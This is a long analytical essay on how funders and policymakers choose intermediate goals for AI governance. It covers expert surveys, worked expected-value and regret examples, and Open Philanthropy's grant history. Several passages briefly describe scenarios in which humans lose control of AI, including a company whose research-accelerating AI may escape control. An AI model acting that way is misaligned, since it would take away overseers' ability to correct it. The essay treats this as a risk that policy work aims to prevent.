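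The five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so they were practically tied. They included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe varied more, from 12.8 per cent for false information to 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophic" included any loss of more than $100 billion, so a funder who cares mainly about human extinction could reasonably rank the same risks very differently.

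The experts also gave estimates for a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They put the probability of a catastrophe in that world at 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 7 per cent for competition between developers. Both figures are about 10 percentage points lower than the original estimates, which is a larger proportional reduction for competition.

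The estimates do not establish that competition is the easier problem to reduce, because the experts were free to imagine any measures and may have had different ones in mind. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the largest falls reflect how tractable the risks are, work already under way, or the fact that a high estimate has further to fall. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to find out.

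Without that information, a ranking of risks can easily mislead a funder. Suppose $10 million could remove either one hundredth of a 20 per cent risk or one tenth of a 7 per cent risk. The money would reduce the larger risk by 0.2 percentage points or the smaller one by 0.7, so the smaller risk would be the better target.

The same study also shows how much a ranking depends on the question. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth in the severity ratings, where only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated it.

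Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, worked with The Future Society to rank AI governance priorities. At a civil society event during the Paris AI Action Summit, 61 participants named gaps and proposed ways to fill them. The proposals became 15 priorities, which the two organisations merged into 10 for a ranking survey later that month.

Organisers can make voting easier by merging similar goals, but this can change which goal wins. Suppose 20 per cent of voters put incident reporting first, while three similar proposals for outside audits get 10 per cent each. Incident reporting wins if the audit proposals are separate, but a single audit proposal would probably beat it with 30 per cent.

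Some groups simply publish a list, such as Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, which draws on the organization's policy steering committee. Policymakers can learn from such a list what a committee thinks is important, but not how close other goals came to being included.

Researchers can also ask experts what they expect to happen. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts' forecasts for 2035. Only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules.

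These forecasts are some evidence of which goals are achievable, but not of which would reduce the risk. They also aren't a direct guide to funding, because a grant may add little if experts expect an agreement without any help, and may achieve nothing if they think an agreement is hopeless. The forecast about accidents is perhaps more useful, because it suggests that a funder could have good draft laws ready for when politicians suddenly want them.

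*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, scores a measure by multiplying the chance that a government will adopt it by a rating of how effective it would be. A ban on robocalls that use AI voices scores about 0.66 (0.82 for adoption × 0.8 for effectiveness), while broad legal liability for AI scores only 0.04. In a very small set of past cases, governments adopted all three measures for which public concern was high and the cost to industry was low or moderate. When the cost to industry was high and public concern was lower, four out of five measures that experts favoured failed.

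A funder should consider the chance of adoption, but the score is useful only if "effectiveness" means effectiveness for the funder's own high-level goal. A robocall ban that works perfectly, for example, would do almost nothing to prevent human extinction. Nobody can measure how effective a policy would be at reducing existential risk.

### Reviewing goals one at a time

MichaelA also began a review of intermediate goals for reducing the risk from nuclear weapons, and later proposed finishing and improving it in *Research project idea* (2023). In that proposal, MichaelA writes that many commonly discussed goals may be unachievable, make little difference, or even increase the risk of nuclear war by weakening deterrence.

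The review follows roughly the same template for each goal. The reviewers explain what the goal means, why progress might reduce or increase nuclear risk, and which projects or organisations could help. They then estimate how much progress would change the risk, how hard it would be, which resources it needs most, and what else it would affect. This separates doubts about whether a goal would help from doubts about whether anyone could achieve it.

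The reviewers thought complete nuclear disarmament, for example, would greatly reduce nuclear risk but was almost impossible unless the world changed radically, such as through a world government, transformative AI or a war between great powers. Progress would mainly need advocates with strong political connections and people suited to diplomacy. The reviewers also expected disarmament to lead to more non-nuclear wars and more development of other dangerous technologies. States might want those technologies as substitutes for nuclear weapons, and nuclear threats may currently discourage rivals from developing them.

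For hotlines between all nuclear powers, the reviewers expected a moderate reduction in risk and moderate difficulty. The verbal ratings don't settle whether hotlines should rank above disarmament, though most people would probably put hotlines first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disarmament would remove 90 per cent of the risk and hotlines 5 per cent. A grant that made hotlines one percentage point more likely would then remove 0.05 per cent of the risk in expectation. The same grant would do as much good if it were spent on disarmament and raised the chance of success by only about 1 in 1,800. For a goal described as "almost impossible", the grant could do better than that or much worse.

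The first steps towards a goal can also be easy and useful, while the last are very hard or even harmful. The reviewers therefore listed partial disarmament separately, as a hard goal that would moderately reduce the risk and might lead to slightly more non-nuclear conflict. Similarly, extending a new AI model's safety tests by a month is a very different goal from extending them by five years, even if both count as "more testing before release".

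The reviewers never finished the nuclear review. In some entries, they wrote only that they had run out of time, and many of the later ratings are one person's especially tentative views. The finished part covers ways to make nuclear war less likely. The reviewers also meant to cover ways to limit the harm from a war, ways to help people survive and recover from it, and indirect work such as building up the field. They tentatively thought the finished part was the least promising of the four. Reviewers of a long list would do well to look briefly at every category before examining one in detail.

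A fuller review need not take very long. One version that MichaelA suggests would take 2 to 10 hours for each of more than 20 nuclear goals. At that rate, the 53 AI goals in the survey would take 106 to 530 hours, or roughly three to thirteen weeks of full-time work. Such a review would produce a decent summary of the arguments, though it probably wouldn't settle many disputes. More ambitious options include asking forecasters for numerical estimates, studying what past efforts achieved, and asking critics to look for mistakes.

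He also sees a benefit in finding out what different groups believe about a goal, even if nobody learns who is right. A group may rush ahead with a goal without knowing that others consider it harmful, or hold back from a useful one because it wrongly fears objections. The AI survey could help with both problems even if its exact ranking is unreliable, provided the relevant people see the results.

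### Maps from aims to actions

People who rate goals separately can miss how one goal helps or hinders another. MichaelA therefore also suggests drawing maps or causal diagrams that connect high-level goals to lower-level ones and then to specific interventions. These would make it easier to see what it means for particular interventions if a goal turns out to be very good or very bad.

The top goal on such a map for outside scrutiny of AI developers would be a lower risk of existential accidents. The next goal down would be for developers to correct more of the dangerous faults in their systems, and the one below that would be for outside examiners to find more of those faults. A training programme could provide the skilled examiners this requires. The Illinois audits and the embedded evaluators at AI companies need similar people, so the programme would support both. If researchers found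 that outside scrutiny mostly creates false assurance, an intervention that works only through scrutiny would lose its purpose. The training programme might still be worth funding if its graduates could also develop better assurance methods.

Maps are especially useful when a measure affects the high-level goal in opposite ways. Restricting China's access to advanced chips may help American companies stay ahead, but may also make an agreement with China to slow down less likely. Suppose that staying ahead would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and an agreement would cut it by 4. If the restrictions raised the chance of staying ahead by 20 percentage points and lowered the chance of an agreement by 10, the net effect would be

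0.20 × 2 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.

Small differences in the numbers would determine whether the restrictions reduce or increase the risk. A map makes it easier to notice that these two effects need comparing, but it doesn't include the numbers needed to compare them.

Complete maps also quickly become unmanageable. If each of 53 goals could affect each of the other 52, the map would have 2,756 possible arrows. Whoever draws it has to leave out nearly all of them, and will probably keep the ones that fit what they already believe. A neat diagram can therefore look more objective than a list of opinions even when it isn't.

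Deciding which entries belong on the same level can be hard. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 experts about a tool for analysing AI policies. One expert objected to treating industrial policy as a category alongside safety, national security, competition and civil rights, because those were policy goals and industrial policy was a tool. For example, a subsidy for chip factories might serve national security, and an evaluator who gave it points for both national security and industrial policy could count the same benefit twice.

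The policy analysts in the group asked for a feature linking each provision of a policy to the relevant line of the scoring scheme. This would let them compare similar provisions across policies, which is close to the purpose of the lower part of a goal map.

### Reasoning backwards from the decisive years

You could object that all these methods let people rate a goal highly without knowing how it would lead to a good outcome. A strategist could instead start with the outcome, ask what would have to be true just before it, and work back to something a person could do now. This might also reveal a necessary step missing from everybody's list.

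Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2021), reasoned partly in this way in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He asked longtermist readers, who see influencing the very long-term future as a moral priority, to imagine an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years when people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the key decisions to come from officials in the United States, China and a few other places, from technology companies with huge amounts of computing power, and perhaps from a few semiconductor firms.

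Suppose those officials will need advisers who understand AI and whom they trust. Earning that trust will take years of good service, so some people should start relevant careers well before anyone knows what advice to give. Getting people into these careers early is therefore a goal that a funder can act on even while experts disagree about whether particular regulations would help.

The result depends heavily on when one expects the crunch to start. Someone who in 2021 expected it to start in 2050 could have planned a long career in government. If Amodei's 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents is right, anyone who has just started that career will probably be too junior to help.

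The goals people reach by reasoning backwards also depend on what they think success looks like. Someone whose theory of victory has a few cautious companies staying ahead will reach different goals from someone who wants a treaty. A survey can show which goals have support from people with different theories of victory, and Rethink Priorities hoped its results would help people assess those theories as well as the goals. Reasoning backwards is probably better for finding candidate goals and checking that they would lead to success, while a survey is better for finding out whether other people support them.

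### The 2021 dispute

In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours in the past few years discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and had found very little consensus about which goals would do more good than harm. People did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would lower the existential risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years before, perhaps partly because more people had become experienced enough to have views. He considered the lack of strategic clarity one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking, and warned that several people, including him, had tried to address it without clear success.

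This surprised a commenter called weeatquince, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions. The commenter thought that such work was fairly easy and that almost nobody had tried it, reasoning that a serious attempt would surely have left some public evidence, such as lists of plausible goals, exercises to build consensus, or plans tested against different futures. People at several research groups, including GovAI and CSET, had also told weeatquince that this kind of policy research was not happening.

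Weeatquince proposed, as an example of an easy-to-find goal, that people with influence over AI governance should be well equipped to make good decisions in a crunch. This led to more specific policies, such as making somebody clearly responsible when a military buys software or AI. Weeatquince expected longtermists who looked into the goal and the policies to accept both.

lukeprog replied that there wasn't much of this work at any given time, but that over the years there had been a fair amount in private. It had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. There was no consensus even on goals like the one weeatquince had suggested, which he summarised as making government "generically smarter about AI policy". Some people's objection was less that this would do harm than that it wouldn't be very important. Weeatquince answered that being smart was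 not enough, because officials also needed good incentives and room to act.

The two men or women in this exchange were partly judging different tasks.

Weeatquince looked for goals that few people would call harmful, and broad goals meet that standard fairly easily because they exclude so little. Muehlhauser needed goals clearly worth a large share of a funder's money, and reasons that would persuade people who began with a different view.

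Weeatquince was largely right that too little of this work was public. When analysis stays private, outsiders cannot correct it or build on it, and may unknowingly repeat it. Rethink Priorities' survey the following year supplied a long list of plausible goals and a way to see where people agreed, two of the things weeatquince had found lacking. The nuclear reviewers also supported the claim that the work is feasible. They thought evaluating a given set of goals was a well-defined task that needed no rare insight, though they described most of their own conclusions as very tentative.

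Despite Muehlhauser's pessimism about consensus, the GovAI survey, in which he took part, shows that experts can agree on a long list of sensible practices for companies. But the respondents did not have to say which practices mattered most, and that was the harder part of his problem. Five years after his post, people who had thought carefully about whether slowing AI down would reduce the risk still disagreed, so he seems to have been right that a convincing ranking is difficult.

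A small experiment could test how difficult it is to rank these goals. Two teams with different views on AI could each spend a few weeks independently ranking the same 53 goals. If their rankings were similar, weeatquince's optimism would look justified. If they differed, the teams could exchange their reasons and rank the goals again. A funder could then start by investigating any large disagreements that remained.

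## Choosing goals when the future is uncertain

The value of achieving a goal depends on what else happens. A reliable way to check how another country uses its AI chips is nearly essential if the plan is a treaty with China, but matters much less if the plan is for American companies to stay ahead without a treaty. Funders have to choose goals without knowing which plan governments will follow or how fast AI will improve.

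### Two plans and the goals they need

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes in detail how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only delay it until the world is ready.

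*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the plan, describes the two countries agreeing to a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Life would still change quickly, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Other proposals of this kind have no fixed end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the same two countries limit training and dangerous research until development can go ahead without the risks.

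Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and regulate later. They think a treaty against frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. They also doubt that anyone can predict which rules transformative AI will need. For example, they cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But they would spend almost without limit on expertise and information. If AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, they argue, a measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth the money.

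The goal of *AI 2040* is to slow the training of new models, which Winter and Bullock would consider a mistake without clear evidence of danger. *AI 2040* depends on verification technology, which has no prominent place in Winter and Bullock's plan. Officials who understand AI would be useful in both plans.

The value of each plan also depends on how the future turns out. If AI progress stalled, a hard-won treaty would have delayed nothing, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of their own measures would be redundant.

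### A worked example with three futures

Suppose a funder can support only one of three goals and expects one of three futures to occur. In the first, the main danger is that people lose control of AI. In the second, a less careful rival state overtakes the leading developers. In the third, AI improves slowly. The numbers below are invented and stand for units of benefit.

| Goal | Loss of control is the main danger | A rival state overtakes | Progress is slow |
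|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the training of new models | +10 | −8 | 0 |
| Secure models against theft | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| Get developers to report publicly | +2 | +1 | +1 |

If the funder thinks the three futures are equally likely, slowing training has an expected value of (10 − 8 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 units. Security is worth 2.67 and reporting 1.33, so security wins. Now suppose the funder puts the chances at 70, 10 and 20 per cent. Slowing is then worth

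0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2 units,

against 2.7 for security and 1.7 for reporting. The best goal has changed, although the funder's beliefs about what each goal would do in each future are the same as before.

Choosing by expected value makes sense for someone who has reliable probabilities and would accept an equal chance of gaining or losing the same amount. For a funder with no idea of the probabilities, even equal odds are not neutral, because they depend on how the funder divides up the futures. If the funder splits the first future into a sudden loss of control and a gradual one, with the same payoffs, there are four futures, and equal odds give loss of control a 50 per cent chance instead of 33. Slowing now beats security by 3 units to 2.75.

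The futures must also exclude one another, or their probabilities won't add up to 100 per cent. Published scenarios often don't meet this condition. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties about AI into five stories. According to the report, the real future will include elements of each. Officials could still use these stories to test where a policy fails, but giving each a 20 per cent chance and calculating an average would make no sense.

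*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging strategies across several plausible futures, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting gives reliable predictions. A funder can do this without probabilities by comparing regret, the gap between what a goal achieves in some future and what the best available goal would have achieved there. If the funder slows training and the rival overtakes, the result is −8 when security would have brought +4, a regret of 12. The largest regret for security is 7, in the future where slowing would have gained 10, and the largest for reporting is 8. A funder who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will therefore choose security.

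This rule gives a very unlikely future as much weight as a likely one. Someone 99 per cent sure that loss of control was the main danger would still have to choose security, and would almost certainly give up 7 units by doing so.

The rule's result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the funder adds a complete ban on training to the list, worth +16, −20 and −5 in the three futures. The ban's largest regret is 24, the highest of the four goals. But the ban raises the best result in the first future from 10 to 16, which raises security's largest regret to 13. Slowing's largest regret is still 12, so slowing is now the best goal by this rule. A funder who uses this rule should be careful about which extreme proposals go on the list.

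Reporting never comes first in the table because security does at least as well in every future. But the table leaves out anything the funder might learn from the reports, which could be most of their value.

### Testing policies by writing the story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test that needs no numbers. Whoever proposes a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. The people and governments in the story have to pursue their own interests. If the policy aims to beat China to artificial general intelligence, for example, the writer must explain what the United States would do in the year before China caught up.

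The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that outperformed human programmers, but much of the technology needed to verify one didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its current priorities to match.

A policy that works in the story could still be bad, since the story may be unlikely. People also tend to think an event is more probable once they have imagined it in detail, so the group recommends policies that would work in many other stories too. One reader objected that leaders often don't follow their country's interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. A writer can address this by adding a version in which a leader acts on impulse, but could always add more such versions.

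In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh looks for American policies that pass this kind of test. He sorts the possible futures into four plans. Plan A is an international agreement to slow AI down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China without a strong agreement, then uses that lead to work on making AI safe. In Plan C, AI companies race with little government involvement, but the leading ones are somewhat concerned about safety. In Plan D, the leader of the race isn't concerned about safety.

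Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest but also the least likely. He therefore wants policies that make Plan A or B more likely, or that help the world cope with any of the four plans. So his two priorities are for the US government to understand what AI companies are building and to prepare for an agreement with China. Both are intermediate goals, since many actions could serve them.

Marsh considered only two specific policies safe enough to recommend with confidence. One is a joint congressional committee on artificial general intelligence, which might last two years and could summon company leaders and demand confidential documents. The existing committees are overburdened, and few of their members know much about the subject. The joint committee is an intervention because Congress could create it more or less as Marsh describes.

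Marsh calls the other "sensible chip policy". The government would keep a register of advanced AI chips and their owners, starting with what its intelligence agencies can find out. It would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. This equipment would let companies keep serving customers. They would fight any agreement that required them to unplug their chips, because they would lose most of their income. Chip policy is still closer to a goal than an intervention, because nobody has built the equipment yet and Marsh does not specify the threshold for registering a chip.

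He was less sure about data centres secure enough to resist a foreign state's spies. They would make models much harder to steal, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to see how far AI had advanced, so a company might set off an intelligence explosion in secret. He also noted that companies have less reason to rush ahead if they expect rivals to steal their models. He listed this policy among five that he tentatively liked but couldn't recommend with the same confidence.

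His doubt matters for the worked example, where security had the highest expected value under equal odds. If secrecy changed security's score in the loss-of-control future from +3 to −3, its expected value would fall to 0.67, the same as slowing, and reporting would have the highest at 1.33. Reporting would also have the smallest maximum regret. A goal's apparent safety can therefore depend largely on a single entry in the table, and people who would all describe the goal as "better security" may disagree about that entry.

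Marsh gives his reasons but not the stories behind them, so it is hard to check whether a rejected policy failed in most of the stories or only one.

### The 23 low-regret recommendations

The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much longer list, with 23 recommendations that meet five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers of automated AI research prove unlikely. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

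These criteria are less strict than they may look, because "low-regret" here doesn't mean anyone calculated the regret in each future. The third criterion mainly protects against wasted effort if the danger turns out to be small, and the fourth offers some protection if a rival takes the lead. A measure could meet all the criteria and still make little difference if the danger is real.

The broad ban on new data centres that the institute warns against is the clearest example of a failing proposal, because it doesn't meet the second criterion. Fist and colleagues add that the ban would help America's rivals and weaken America's position in talks with them. They would instead let communities volunteer to host data centres in return for guaranteed benefits such as tax revenue or school funding.

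Of the 23 recommendations, 14 are closer to goals and nine are closer to interventions, if the test is whether a named body could carry out the proposal roughly as written:

| Area | Closer to a goal | Closer to an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish more about automated AI research; Congress requires openness about its risks | None |
| Government capacity | Clear roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
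| Risk management | None | Federal guidelines for a rapid rise in capabilities |
| Verification | Ability to monitor computing power abroad | A consortium with industry; test hardware; prizes; a verifiable data centre; two agencies' research programmes |
| Resilience | Stronger cybersecurity; stronger biosecurity | None |
| Competition with China | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment; tighter controls on chips; less copying of American models; knowledge of who buys American chips; enough electricity; enough data centres | Security guidelines and a prototype secure facility |
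| Diplomacy | Cooperation between national AI institutes | Joint guidelines through the US–China AI dialogue |

A few could go in either column. The consortium, for example, is a named body with a list of tasks, but Fist and colleagues say it could take several forms, including one with no government involvement. They also recommend an intervention for many of the goals. To tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, for instance, they recommend the MATCH Act, a bill that would require controls across all of China on a type of machine essential for making AI chips.

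Marsh and the institute agree about a chip register, verification, more expertise in government and talks with China. Their agreement is encouraging because they used different tests, but both were writing about the same government and probably drew on many of the same ideas. They disagree about export controls on chips. Fist and colleagues estimate that American AI is about eight months ahead of China's, and that the lead could grow to over two years with tighter controls, less copying and theft, and more American data centres. Marsh fears that chip controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain and encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. He is somewhat more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment.

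Both could be right, because a longer lead helps in Plan B and hidden chips do harm in Plan A. The institute's proposals for more electricity and data centres are also meant to lengthen the lead, but a longer lead reduces the danger only if American developers use the extra time to be careful.

The two sides are closer on security than their lists suggest. Fist and colleagues would protect models from theft but also have companies publish much more about their research. This could replace some of the visibility that Marsh expects better security to remove. In the worked example, this would mean funding security and reporting together instead of choosing between them. RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a small demonstration facility with this level of security would cost $37–50 million, so the government could test part of the idea without a large commitment.

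Neither list ranks its items beyond sorting them into groups. This hardly matters for Marsh, with two policies. But if Congress had time for only three of the institute's 23 recommendations, it could tell from the list that all of them are acceptable, but not which to take up first.

### Building skills and institutions to keep options open

Some goals are useful mainly because they let people choose better later. In the worked example, a funder who found out which future was coming before choosing a goal could pick slowing, security or either of the last two as appropriate. With equal odds, the expected value would be

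(10 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 5 units,

compared with 2.67 for choosing security now. Anything that brings this knowledge, such as public reporting or a government office that can test models, could be worth up to 2.33 units on top of its direct benefits.

In 2021, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, advised people to spend years building skills and credibility even though it was not yet clear which goals were worth pursuing. One reason was that knowledge is useless if nobody can act on it. Working in a government or an AI company would also teach people about the pressures there, which should help them judge which goals are realistic.

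Institutions take just as long to build. Winter and Bullock expect it to take years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late. They and Marsh both suggest a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on. Low pay makes it hard to hire them permanently, and Marsh also warns against choosing people for their loyalty to a party or to their boss's views.

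Laws can keep options open or close them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock argue that the limit would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such limits, because amending a law takes many months if it is possible at all. For a similar reason, they opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill. Congress passes so few laws that it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with federal rules.

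In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) makes the same point about the institute's 23 recommendations, which he thinks would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

However, giving a government more options is not always good for everyone else, because officials may use new powers too early or against their political enemies. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, even though a government might need them in a sudden loss of control. Marsh accepts that hiring experts could make bad regulation or a seizure of power more likely, but thinks this is a minor drawback compared with leaving the government ignorant. He is probably right about advisers and testers, but it would be much harder to say the same about a power to take over an AI company.

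### Can acceptable goals be decisive?

A goal that is unlikely to do much harm in any future may also do little good in the future that occurs. In the worked example, security is a safe choice partly because it never changes the outcome very much. If loss of control turns out to be the main danger, security brings 3 units of benefit, while slowing would have brought 10. Some of Muehlhauser's colleagues raised a similar objection to making governments better informed about AI, which they thought would not be decisive.

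The AI Futures Project uses the example of a law making AI companies pay for harm their systems cause. In its scenario, set in 2027, an American company is using an AI to speed up its own research fifty-fold and doesn't know whether that AI is safe. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but stopping would lose its lead over a Chinese competitor that is two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't help the company avoid this choice. The group accepts that a modest policy can still be worthwhile as part of a larger package, and that the law would look better in a scenario about misuse.

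Supporters of modest goals can reply that some of these goals make the decisive measures possible. A chip register doesn't slow anybody down, but without one neither country could be confident that the other was keeping to an agreement. Winter and Bullock also argue that people who favour much stricter rules should support preparatory measures in the meantime, because these can actually pass. Better-informed officials would then write any later rules.

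This reply only works if governments act in time. Suppose the funder in the worked example waits to learn which future is coming, and waiting does no harm unless loss of control is the main danger. In that future, the funder has a 50 per cent chance of learning early enough to slow training, and otherwise has to settle for security. If the futures are equally likely, waiting is worth 3.83 units, compared with 2.67 for choosing security at once. But for the funder who puts the chance of that future at 70 per cent, waiting is worth 5.15 units, while slowing training immediately is worth 6.2. This funder should wait only if the chance of learning in time is above about 71 per cent.

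Different estimates of that chance could explain much of the difference between the two plans. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Someone who expects only a few weeks between the first clear warning and the point of no return has little reason to wait for the warning.

The Institute for Progress has proposed federal guidelines that would partly address this uncertainty by setting thresholds for its form of pacing in advance. One possible threshold is an AI finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption. The guidelines would also describe how to shift a company's resources, so that nobody would have to invent a procedure during a crisis. But crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider shifting resources, and they could still take months to decide.

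## How funders use intermediate goals

Since 2020, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has publicly explained how it chooses goals in AI governance. Over that period, it went from trusting hardly any goals to committing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### From a foundation grant to dismantled warheads

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account of the grants with a success from nuclear policy. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and more than a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing the spread of those weapons. In one of its reports, Ash Carter and others warned of destruction on a scale not seen since 1945 if even 0.01 per cent of the weapons (about three) fell into the wrong hands.

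Shortly before the report came out, Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed behind with three of the senators' staff to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act. It provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

| Step | Who acted | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Soviet weapons from terrorists and hostile states | Everyone below | High-level goal |
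| Secure and dismantle the weapons | Former Soviet states, with American help | Intermediate goal |
| Fund the task force | The two foundations | Intervention |
| Write the report and brief the senators | Carter and his co-authors | Intervention |
| Pass the Nunn-Lugar Act | Congress | Intervention |
| More than 7,616 warheads dismantled or eliminated by 2013 | The programme the Act created | Indicator for the intermediate goal |

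The warheads equal about 28 per cent of the 1991 stockpile, so the programme clearly made progress towards its intermediate goal. But nobody knows how many would otherwise have been stolen.

It is also unclear how much credit the foundations deserve. In a book he later co-wrote, Carter recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. But Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. If the foundations' work raised the Act's chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, it would still account for about 760 warheads in expectation, which is the kind of result funders seek through hits-based giving.

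The foundations had one great advantage over a funder of AI governance, because hardly anyone thought unguarded warheads might be good. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He did not think AI risks resembled loose nuclear weapons, or that arms control for AI was urgent.

### Four kinds of grant in 2020

Muehlhauser had no list of AI goals that he trusted as much, so he spread the money over four kinds of work. Some grants, such as those to GovAI, paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals would help. Others supported the few goals he already favoured, such as better assurance methods. A third group built up the field through scholarships, career advice, professional networks and new institutions. The rest paid for training and advice for governments and companies, such as the Wilson Center's AI seminars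 for congressional staff.

Only the assurance grants depended on having picked a fairly specific goal. If assurance had turned out to be a mistake, a scholarship holder could have worked on something else, and a congressional aide who understood AI would still have been useful. Building the field is itself an intermediate goal, but it leaves most of the choice for later, and the funder is betting that the people it supports will choose well.

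Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. He guessed that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to governance, while the others also paid for things like technical research. These estimates played no official part in the budget. Annual spending is a poor guide to which goals the funder valued most, because it depended heavily on available staff time and on which opportunities arose.

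### The three bottlenecks of 2021

A year later, writing as lukeprog, he explained why he could not spend money in this area as fast as he wanted.

One bottleneck was that very few people shared the longtermist outlook behind the grants. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide did, partly because 40 per cent of some 6,500 active effective altruists had named the long-term future as their top cause. Fewer still had the skills for AI governance. Another bottleneck was the lack of strategic clarity about which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. The last was that he found it hard to define research that would provide this clarity and could be done by people without a longtermist outlook.

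If goals had been clearer, the shortage of longtermists would have mattered much less. A funder that is confident that making AI models harder to steal would reduce the risk from AI can pay any good security engineer to work on this and test the software at the end, even if the engineer thinks talk of human extinction is silly. But if the funder only knows that it wants AI to turn out well, the grantee has to decide what to work on, both at the start and throughout the project. The funder then needs someone whose judgement about the long-term future it trusts, which limits it mostly to people who share its worldview.

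The bottlenecks also made one another worse. Research could have produced clearer goals, but a researcher studying which goals matter has to decide what counts as mattering, so the funder had to look for these researchers in the same small group. As a partial remedy, lukeprog suggested that people close to the key decisions pick out narrow questions that others could answer without knowing the whole context. Rethink Priorities later cited his two posts as a reason for its survey of goals.

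Open Philanthropy did not fund only longtermists, even though its goals were unclear. The vast majority of its AI governance grants had supported people who, as far as lukeprog knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard the word. He complained that good grants of this sort were hard to find.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen described the early years more positively. They wrote that Open Philanthropy gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. They called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Both accounts are plausible. Funding people who disagree is a sensible hedge for a funder that does not know who is right, but clearer goals would have made it easier to spend the money well.

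### Twelve policy ideas in 2023

In 2020 Muehlhauser declined to list more than a couple of example goals, but in April 2023 he published twelve ideas for US policy that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. He still believed that the United States generally regulates too much, but thought AI was an exception because many experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

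The ideas fall into four groups according to the goal they mainly serve:

| Goal | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Limit the spread of dangerous models | Export controls on frontier models; security requirements for developers; funding for defensive information security |
| Let the government see who is developing what | Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters of them; licensing frontier models; incident reporting |
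| Make models safer | Testing, some of it by independent auditors; funding for research on alignment, evaluation and the inner workings of models; an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety; clearer liability for harm |
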